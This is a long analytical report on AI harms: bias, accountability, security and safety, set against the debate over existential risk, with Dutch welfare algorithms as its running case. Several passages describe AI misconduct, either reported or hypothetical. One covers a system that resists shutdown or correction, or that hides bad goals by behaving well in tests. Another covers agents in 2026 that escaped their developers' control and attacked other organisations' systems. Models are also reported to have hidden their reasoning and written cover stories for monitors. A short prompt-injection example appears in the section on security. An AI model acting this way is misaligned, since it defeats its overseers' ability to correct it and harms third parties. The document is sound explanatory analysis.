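# Bias, accountability, security and safety as near-term concerns about deployed AI systems

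## The four concerns and the claim made for them

Bias, accountability, security and safety are four concerns that researchers, regulators and campaigners raise about artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use. Roughly, the concerns are that these systems treat groups unfairly, that nobody answers for the harm they cause, that adversaries attack them, and that they cause accidents. Many people who work on these problems think they are the realistic worries about AI, and contrast them with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the contrast is mistaken, or that future systems pose the larger danger. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the terms mean, so the terms need to be defined first.

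### How a model comes to act on a person

A deployed system is an AI model together with the software, people and rules around it, in use on real cases. Suppose that a city receives 10,000 welfare claims a year and has enough inspectors to look closely at 1,000 of them. It wants to spend those checks on fraudulent claims, so it hires developers to build a model that picks them out. The developers' training data is an archive of claims that inspectors investigated in past years. For each claim, it contains some facts (size of household, months at the present address, late forms) and the outcome of the investigation. The developers then have to choose a target, which is what the model will predict. The archive records only whether an inspector found something wrong, so an honest mistake about a rent receipt counts as much as a forged payslip. The developers use this outcome as the target even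 though the city wants to find fraud. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of what its owners want.

A computer now adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the archived outcomes as closely as possible. The result is a function that takes the facts of a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to set a threshold, say 0.6, above which a claim goes to an inspector. The data do not settle where the threshold should be, since a lower one catches more irregular claims but also sends inspectors to more people who have done nothing wrong. In this city, a person makes the final decision after asking for bank statements or visiting the home. Another city might suspend payments automatically. Either city then applies the model to the next year's claims, which were not used in training. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended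 Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that the people a model is used on may not resemble the people in its training data.

The example is invented, but two Dutch cities built systems much like it, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the details of both. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Amsterdam's model, which was trained on past investigations, used 15 facts about each applicant and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to a human investigator. *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* covers Rotterdam's model, which used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked every benefit recipient by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. The model's training label also combined deliberate and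 accidental breaches of the rules.

### Where each concern enters

Suppose 9,500 of the invented city's 10,000 claims are in order. The model flags 1,000 claims, and inspectors find an irregularity in 335 of them. The other 665 were in order, so the false positive rate (the share of people without a condition whom the system wrongly flags as having it) is 665 in 9,500, or 7 percent. That average can hide differences between groups. If 7,600 of the correct claims come from people born in the country and 1,900 from people born abroad, the 665 wrong flags might divide into 380 and 285, which gives a rate of 5 percent for the native-born and 15 percent for the foreign-born. A foreign-born claimant who filled in everything correctly would then be three times as likely to be inspected as a native-born claimant who did the same. Bias here means systematic differences in how a system treats groups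 of people, or in the errors it makes about them, that the task cannot justify. Claims under more complicated rules may deserve more checks, so uneven flagging can suggest bias but does not prove it.

One of the 285 asks why the inspector came. The inspector knows only that the score was 0.71. The developers can describe how they trained the model but not why this claim scored high, and the head of the welfare office signed a contract for a tool but never decided anything about this household. The missing element is accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain a system's outcome, and others who can judge that person or body and make them put the outcome right. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) describes it as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a court or an ombudsman, which questions the agent and passes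 judgement. The paper connects failures of accountability in AI with the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can attribute it to any one of them. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens) distinguishes this institutional mechanism from the virtue people mean when they praise an official as "accountable"; only the mechanism is at issue here. Having a human reviewer is not enough to provide it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Amnesty International found that civil servants had to review by hand the people whom a risk model had flagged, but received no information about why the score was high. According to Lighthouse Reports, it remains unclear how large a part that model played in the scandal as a whole.

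Security is a system's resistance to people who deliberately try to make it fail, leak or act for them. A claimant who hears that a long stay at one address lowers the score may report a longer stay. An outsider with no claim may want the bank statements. If the city later adds a language model to summarise claimants' letters, someone can add a line to a letter telling the model to describe the file as complete. Such a line is a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material a language model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions.

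Safety is freedom from unintended harm in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking the system. A recession, for example, might bring in several thousand self-employed claimants whose incomes vary from month to month. If such incomes usually went with undeclared work in the old files, the model would give the new claimants high scores, and inspectors would question people who had only lost customers. Amsterdam may have had a version of this problem. More than half the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while its staff had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. When the city ran the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, investigations mostly increased and the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city shelved the pilot that November. Lighthouse Reports suspected that the threshold was too low for the real population, though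 it found the decline in performance as a whole hard to attribute.

### Words that mislead

Security and safety are easy to confuse because failures of either can cause the same damage. A family loses its payments whether the cause was a recession or an intruder. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy channel. To catch accidental corruption, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This doesn't stop an eavesdropper, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. A system can therefore pass every test for accidental failures and still be vulnerable to attack. Each kind of failure can also lead to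 the other, as when a hijacked car crashes or when a model that checks its input too little is easier to manipulate.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes the two differently. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the protection of the system from adversaries. By these definitions, if someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, the trick is a security failure and the damage the code does to third parties is a safety matter. The distinction by intent is simpler, and the chapters on security and safety use it. Unlike Lin and colleagues, who count bias as a kind of safety failure, this report treats bias separately.

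The word "bias" is also ambiguous. To a statistician it means a systematic distortion of a result, as opposed to random errors that cancel out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) give this definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, and add that it is too narrow to cover the risks. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased in the statistician's sense but treats nobody unfairly. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) considers the converse case, in which crime could be measured perfectly. The data would then be free of statistical bias, but not of what the paper calls societal bias, because crime rates reflect objectionable social arrangements, including the way a society defines crime. The same problem could arise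 with the welfare model. If the city prints its forms in only one language, foreign-born claimants will make more mistakes, and a perfectly accurate model will flag more of them. The model would have no statistical bias, but whether the city had treated these people unfairly would still be an open question. Mitchell and colleagues warn that problems of this sort may have no technical solution. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly objects that defining bias as a gap between prediction and truth leaves out both the harm and the social conditions behind it.

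"Safety" is the most confusing of the four terms, because a whole research field is called "AI safety" and much of it is about existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want the term to cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias. They concede that people in the field often speak and act as if it meant catastrophic risk from future systems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating the two, citing their review of 383 papers, in which the largest group deals with noisy data and outliers. But their search terms included "robust", which would bring in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their review shows that there is a large literature on everyday safety, but not what most self-described safety researchers do.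 From here on, "safety" alone means freedom from unintended harm in ordinary use, and work on extinction is called "existential risk".

### What "near-term" runs together

The four concerns are usually labelled "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared the definitions that various writers had given and found four separate questions in them: whether the systems are today's or much more advanced ones, how soon the impacts come, how certain and well understood the impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one question and long-term on another. Injustices from present-day scoring systems, for example, might lead to inequality that lasts for generations, which would be a distant effect of a current technology. Someone who expects very advanced systems within a few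 years can consistently regard existential risk as near in time and highly uncertain.

Treating these questions as one has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. He offered this as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed that superhuman AI was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today. Tractability is how much of a problem an added unit of effort can be expected to solve. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was also making a point about tractability when he famously compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about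 overpopulation on Mars. His stated reason was that nobody can work productively on the problem yet, though the comparison sounds like a claim about when advanced AI will arrive.

"Realistic" has the same defect as "near-term". It describes at most how certain a concern is, but it also seems to settle how important the concern is. Forecasts also don't explain everyone's priorities. A person may put present harms first out of a special obligation to people now alive, or to the worst off, and would do so whatever the experts predicted.

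### From a shared letter to a quarrel

The contrast was much weaker in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for research to make AI beneficial as well as capable. Etzioni and Bostrom both signed it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the research agenda behind the letter that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which covers both short-term and long-term priorities. Verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security and control appear under both. The short-term list also includes liability and privacy, but it barely touches on bias, coming closest when it remarks that income disparities from automation may fall along lines of race, class and gender.

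The two halves of the agenda soon had separate defenders. By 2016 the AI scholar Kate Crawford was calling existential worries a distraction from real problems with existing AI. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone described two hostile camps. Those focused on near-term problems thought long-term fears were overblown, while those focused on long-term risks thought them far more important than anything near-term. The quarrel became public in 2023, when hundreds of AI professors and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and critics replied that such talk drew attention away from harms already happening.

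Three claims in that dispute can be tested. The advocates of present harms say they have better evidence, because an auditor can count wrongly flagged claimants but has no extinctions to count. This may well be right, but a harm that is easier to document need not be larger, and the records may be much better for some of the four concerns than for others. The advocates also say that present harms are easier to fix. Amsterdam is a difficult case for this claim, since the city set out to build a fair model, tested it with some care and gave it up. Finally, they say that the two agendas compete, so that money, attention and legislation for one leave less for the other. Whether that is true depends on how budgets and parliaments work, and it could be false even if present harms were both better documented and easier to fix.

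## The case for putting present harms first

People put present harms first for two different reasons. Some argue from justice, saying that AI systems hurt people who already had little power, and that the companies and agencies that chose to use the systems should answer for the harm. Others predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, slowly enough for people to find and correct most mistakes. Evidence against this prediction would barely weaken the argument from justice.

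### The argument from justice

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for the safety of their products.

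The case for putting present harms first starts with identifiable victims. A foreign-born claimant whom a welfare model wrongly flags has a name and a case file, and was often already poorer than most people. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI systems "excoded" and writes that she thinks of them when others talk about existential risk.

These harms also result from people's decisions. Rotterdam chose to use a score to decide whom to investigate. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, concluded in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that companies should have to show that they are not doing harm, so that the public does not have to discover it afterwards.

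On this view, talk of future machines makes it harder to see the decisions people make about today's systems. If the danger is that an AI will one day pursue goals of its own, then the blame falls on the AI, the company that built it can pose as a worried expert, and an official who bought a scoring tool gets no scrutiny.

The most developed account of how this happens is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject a way of reasoning about those risks that they associate with longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They think this reasoning begins by assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as general as a human's, is bound to arrive. In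 their view, people who accept this stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to give AGI the right goals.

The priorities then follow from a calculation. Suppose a government can either protect 100,000 people from wrongly losing their benefits or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, and people could argue for either. If a trillion future people count as well, it saves about a million more, which no programme for benefit claimants can match.

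Müller and Spielkamp object both to the probabilities in such calculations and to adding everything up. Unlike the chance of a coin landing heads, which comes from repeated trials, the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so writing it as a number makes it look better founded than it is. Adding everything up looks neutral, but it leaves out moral views that can't be expressed as a figure, such as the belief that a state may not take away an innocent person's income, whatever the benefits elsewhere. They also suspect that the calculation is biased towards simple disasters over complicated ones. For example, violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against some later threat to civilisation. They call this route to collapse "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI, which is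 itself a guess about probability, and they concede that the suspected bias needs empirical study.

Finally, they argue that the focus on extinction suits the AI industry. A company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds humans in most domains, because profits continue if the AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Regulation of present harms would cost the company money now. AlgorithmWatch instead proposes assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, investigating what particular systems do to particular people, and giving those people a say in whether anyone should use the systems.

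### The argument from ignorance of the future

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for a similar priority in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* after the extinction statement of May 2023. They say that forecasting the near future of AI is useful, but that the unknowns grow exponentially as the forecast reaches further ahead, until planning around it becomes impractical. This might be because the chances of error compound. If a forecast depends on ten developments in a row, and a forecaster has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole forecast comes true about one time in nine.

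Richards and colleagues also argue that people would see the danger coming. AI systems depend on humans to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. An AI that killed everyone would destroy its own support unless machines had taken over all that work, and full automation of the economy would take a long time and be hard to miss. Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another warning. They call these stages checkpoints, at which people could decide that extinction had become a realistic threat and act. Until then, they would leave some researchers working on the risk but would not make it a global priority, because legislatures and scholars have limited attention.

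Richards and colleagues also call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", which is itself a long-range forecast. If nobody can see far enough ahead to plan for the disaster, it is hard to see how anyone can rule it out. The checkpoints also help only if somebody is watching for them and has the means to stop what happens next, and both take preparation.

### What survives the replies

The best reply to the justice-based case is that concern about existential risk does not depend on counting the trillion future people. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, including every benefit claimant. A 1 percent chance of it amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so even a person who cares only about the living, or only about their rights, has reason to worry. The reply then depends on whether the chance is anywhere near 1 percent. Müller and Spielkamp's objection to the way people calculate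 it does not settle this, because a poorly founded probability may be too low as easily as too high.

The charge of determinism is also too broad. Müller and Spielkamp illustrate its pessimistic form with an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, but the article's title demands that humanity shut AI development down. Someone who thought the outcome inevitable would be unlikely to demand that. Commercial interests are not all on one side either. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks worrying about extinction is a distraction, is a vice president at Google. People can also fear rogue machines and still hold their makers responsible. After AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools and accounts) escaped their developers' control during tests in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that companies should be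 liable for whatever their agents do.

These objections don't defeat the central claim of the justice-based case, because it is about what people owe to those they have wronged. A city that wrongly stops a family's payments has to restore them, even if there are greater dangers elsewhere. But this obligation falls mainly on the city, its suppliers and the bodies that supervise them. A young researcher or a charitable foundation choosing where to help has wronged nobody, and so has a much weaker reason to put present harms first.

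### AI as normal technology

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the other version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will affect society through the same slow processes as earlier tools. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

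They distinguish stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into applications people can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use an application, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to workplaces, habits and laws. A laboratory can make rapid progress at invention while the later stages hardly advance.

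Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners saved little by installing electric power. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant training and organising workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of the same pattern in generative AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but most used it so seldom that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

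Diffusion is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for such caution is that a complicated model can fail in ways its tests do not reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis.

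The need for real-world testing also slows innovation. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons from his work: developers have to wait for a system to meet failures it can learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to leave time for correction. An organisation will try a system on smaller decisions before trusting it with an important one. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies benefit commercially from keeping their systems under control. Waymo, the self-driving company they consider most careful,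 did better than Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. They admit that this did not hold for social media, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car.

"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. A risk is speculative in this sense if nobody yet knows whether it is really zero and research could find out. For example, when astronomers put the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent, the true chance was either zero or one, and further measurement settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation would not remove the uncertainty. If AI is a normal technology, the larger dangers come from people using it for their own ends,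 and they include entrenched discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance.

The asteroid comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because AI's effects will depend on the behavior of many developers and users over many years, which looks more like the nuclear case. Even a risk that may turn out to be zero can be worth insuring against until someone has measured it.

### Resilience, and when to do more

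Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advocate resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful models, for instance by licensing developers or banning the release of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

They explain the preference with the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. If its makers train it to refuse such requests, it becomes useless to marketers, and the thief can split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Similarly, they propose guarding against biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials. They also fear that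 restricting models would leave a few companies in control, so that one leak or one shared flaw could do great damage.

Many resilience measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they also favour competition and open models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say policymakers should pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course. The drawback is real, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

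The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify a government in banning the sale of products it considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in a later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by defining what makes an intervention extraordinary. By their definition, an extraordinary intervention restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example by emergency decree. They argued that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially when a less restrictive measure would do.

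Some measures pass the test. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest step, and they think voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. They object to lasting attempts to keep capabilities scarce. Nuclear nonproliferation required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked to the extent it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep capabilities scarce, a government would have to restrict more and more of what people may publish.

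Kapoor and Narayanan make two admissions that weaken the case. The first is that a criminal can use a new capability the day it appears, while a hospital needs years to reorganise around it, so the slow adoption that protects jobs does not protect against misuse. The second is that resilience requires legislatures to allocate money and agencies to work together, which they say the US federal government does badly. They respond that it should learn to do this better. That is sensible, but if it doesn't, policymakers will have to choose between an imperfect restriction and relying on a defence that nobody has built.

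### Where the two versions disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor and AlgorithmWatch all distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk and fear the concentration of power in a few companies. They disagree about whether the spread of AI is welcome. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow diffusion as a safeguard but also an obstacle to benefits. They want governments to experiment with AI, for example to guide people through complicated tax and welfare rules, and they warn that an overly cautious agency may lose the public's trust. AlgorithmWatch would first ask who wants the system and who can refuse it.

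They differ in the same way on regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be a mistake to label the whole field of benefits decisions "high-risk", because the field includes both software that reads scanned forms and software that decides who gets paid. When they appeal to liberty, they usually mean people's freedom to build and use AI, whereas Müller and Spielkamp usually mean the rights of people on whom others use it.

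By November 2026 the disagreement had become more explicit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and criticised two groups. One thinks superintelligence will sweep every institution aside, and the other treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and works to limit the adoption of AI. They grant that delay can provide useful time but object to it as an end in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They do not name the justice-based critics, though campaigns against automated decisions could fit the description. Some critics of AI reject the whole vocabulary. The education writer Audrey Watters, for example, gave a talk that month titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

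### The prediction in 2026

On the economy, the prediction has held up so far. In 2026, Thompson read the figures as showing average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. But this is weak evidence, because people who expect a sudden change in a few years would also expect the years before it to look ordinary.

Capabilities have improved much faster than the economy has changed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of machine learning researchers in July that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He does not think this counts against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their argument does not depend on capabilities reaching a limit, and that a breakthrough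 announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. That is reasonable, since the theory concerns what happens after invention, but it also means that much of the news about AI can neither confirm nor refute the theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no evolutionary reason for humans to be nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes tools and training, and that forecasting is limited by how unpredictable events are. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models have since overtaken the median member of the public and, if the trend continues, will match the best human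 forecasters around the middle of 2027. The forecasting prediction still holds, but may not for much longer. On persuasion, experiments have found that a model given personal details about its opponent usually wins over more people in debate than a human does. But changing an opinion does the listener little harm, so these experiments do not test whether AI is better at persuading people to act against their own interests.

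Kapoor and Narayanan's views on cybersecurity have held up less well. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. By September 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had acted outside their developers' control, and some had attacked other organisations' systems. After these incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI might plausibly tip the balance towards attackers, and they called for urgent action. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a model is being developed or tested. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking.

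The admission about development weakens the original argument more than the others do, because an agent that attacks another company during a test causes harm before anyone has adopted it. The original argument placed nearly all of the risk at deployment, where slow adoption gives people time to react.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their view in one important respect. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, so the public learned of the problem early and reacted strongly. This fairly describes the agents that were caught, but the incidents are little evidence of how often others escape notice, because an agent that hid its actions well would not have appeared among the cases.

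The largest remaining question is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better successor. Alexander considers this central to the dispute. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would hold even if this happened, because the obstacles to using AI are external to the technology. They acknowledged in a footnote, however, that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind.

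Their group has tried to measure how close it is. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the test covered only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They accept that agents are already speeding up research where a computer can check the result, such as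 making AI systems run more efficiently, but they doubt that such gains will add up to general self-improvement.

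## The case for giving existential risk equal or greater weight

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics took the executives' signatures as a sign that the warning suited the industry, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society also signed, many of whom don't share the executives' interests. Also in May 2023, Hinton announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The philosophers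 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had already argued the case in their books *Superintelligence* (2014) and *The Precipice* (2020).

People who hold this view generally accept that AI is already doing harm. Stuart Russell, who also signed, had helped write the 2015 research agenda that covered liability and privacy as well as the control of advanced systems. Proponents argue that even if every present harm is real, preventing extinction deserves at least as much effort.

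### How AI could cause extinction

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to existential catastrophe. In the first, people use AI to make weapons or accidentally cause a disaster with it. In 2022, researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might produce a pathogen, which would be worse because it spreads.

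On the second route, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival. The argument starts with a problem similar to the welfare model's. The city wanted to find fraud, but its developers could only give the model a record of irregularities. Advocates think nobody can write down everything people want, so a far more capable system would also aim at something slightly wrong. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

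The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, acquires resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system would therefore have a reason to resist attempts to switch it off or correct it. If it were also good at AI research, it might begin the recursive self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. By the time people noticed that its goal was mistaken, it might be much better than they are at planning and persuasion.

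A sceptic can reject any of these steps. In particular, the argument assumes a system that plans and acts. A welfare model that only returns a score does neither, so the reasoning about self-preservation does not apply to it.

### The expected loss

The argument from scale uses expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that AI has a probability *p* of causing human extinction this century, and that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. If each death counts equally, regardless of how many years the victim had left, and future generations are ignored, the expected loss is *p* × 8 billion deaths. Suppose also that a research programme can remove one hundredth of the risk, for example by lowering it from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

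| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives the programme saves on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 800 million | 8 million |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 |

The research programme saves more lives in expectation than an equally expensive programme that is certain to save 10,000 lives whenever *p* is above 1 in 8,000. Counting a trillion future people as well lowers that threshold to about 1 in a million.

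The assumed reduction matters as much as the probability. If the programme removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, *p* would have to exceed 1.25 percent for the research to do better. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it doesn't show how many wrongly stopped benefits would equal one death.

### Why not wait for evidence

Regulators mostly learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened and engineers change the design. A city that discovers its welfare model is unfair can stop using it and repay people. Learning this way requires survivors who can apply the lesson. Swoboda and colleagues write that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, humanity "likely gets only one chance" to respond correctly. The same would hold for a permanent collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive but nobody could reverse.

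Early evidence of safety may also be misleading. A system with bad goals that could not yet escape control would gain nothing by trying, so it might behave as well in tests as a system with good goals. Its record of safe operation would keep growing until it became able to escape.

Events in 2026 complicate this argument, because AI agents escaped control during tests and attacked other organisations' systems long before any of them could have threatened humanity. At least some failures therefore appear early and on a small scale. Advocates can answer that more capable agents may be harder to catch. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cites people familiar with the companies' internal debates who say that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for monitors. If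 those anonymous accounts are right, an absence of incidents will become less reassuring as models improve.

Advocates argue that the problem is neglected because the people best placed to prevent extinction would receive little of the benefit. A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, while everyone, including the rival, benefits from the added safety. Future generations would gain most, but they cannot pay for prevention or vote for it. Where few people work on a large problem, one more researcher may also find easier problems to work on than in a crowded field. These incentives remain, but the problem is less neglected than when Bostrom wrote. Leading companies now publish long risk reports and let outsiders review them, so the problem is neglected mainly in comparison with efforts to make models more capable.

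### Guesses and very small chances

Nobody has measured *p*, and the available estimates, including survey results, are guesses. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a more recent estimate from inside the industry. Field also cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, in which roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

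Proponents reply that a decision does not require an exact figure. In the example above, it only matters whether *p* is above or below 1 in 8,000, and being confident that it is below would require a great deal of knowledge about machines that do not yet exist. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an uncertain probability as zero, but a weaker defence of the whole calculation, because the size of the reduction is also a guess.

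Multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of lives at stake also has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. It can let tiny probabilities of vast losses justify almost any demand. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use it to save 10²⁰ lives, and you think there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. By multiplication, handing over the wallet saves 100 million lives on average, and if you still hesitate, the stranger can name a larger number.

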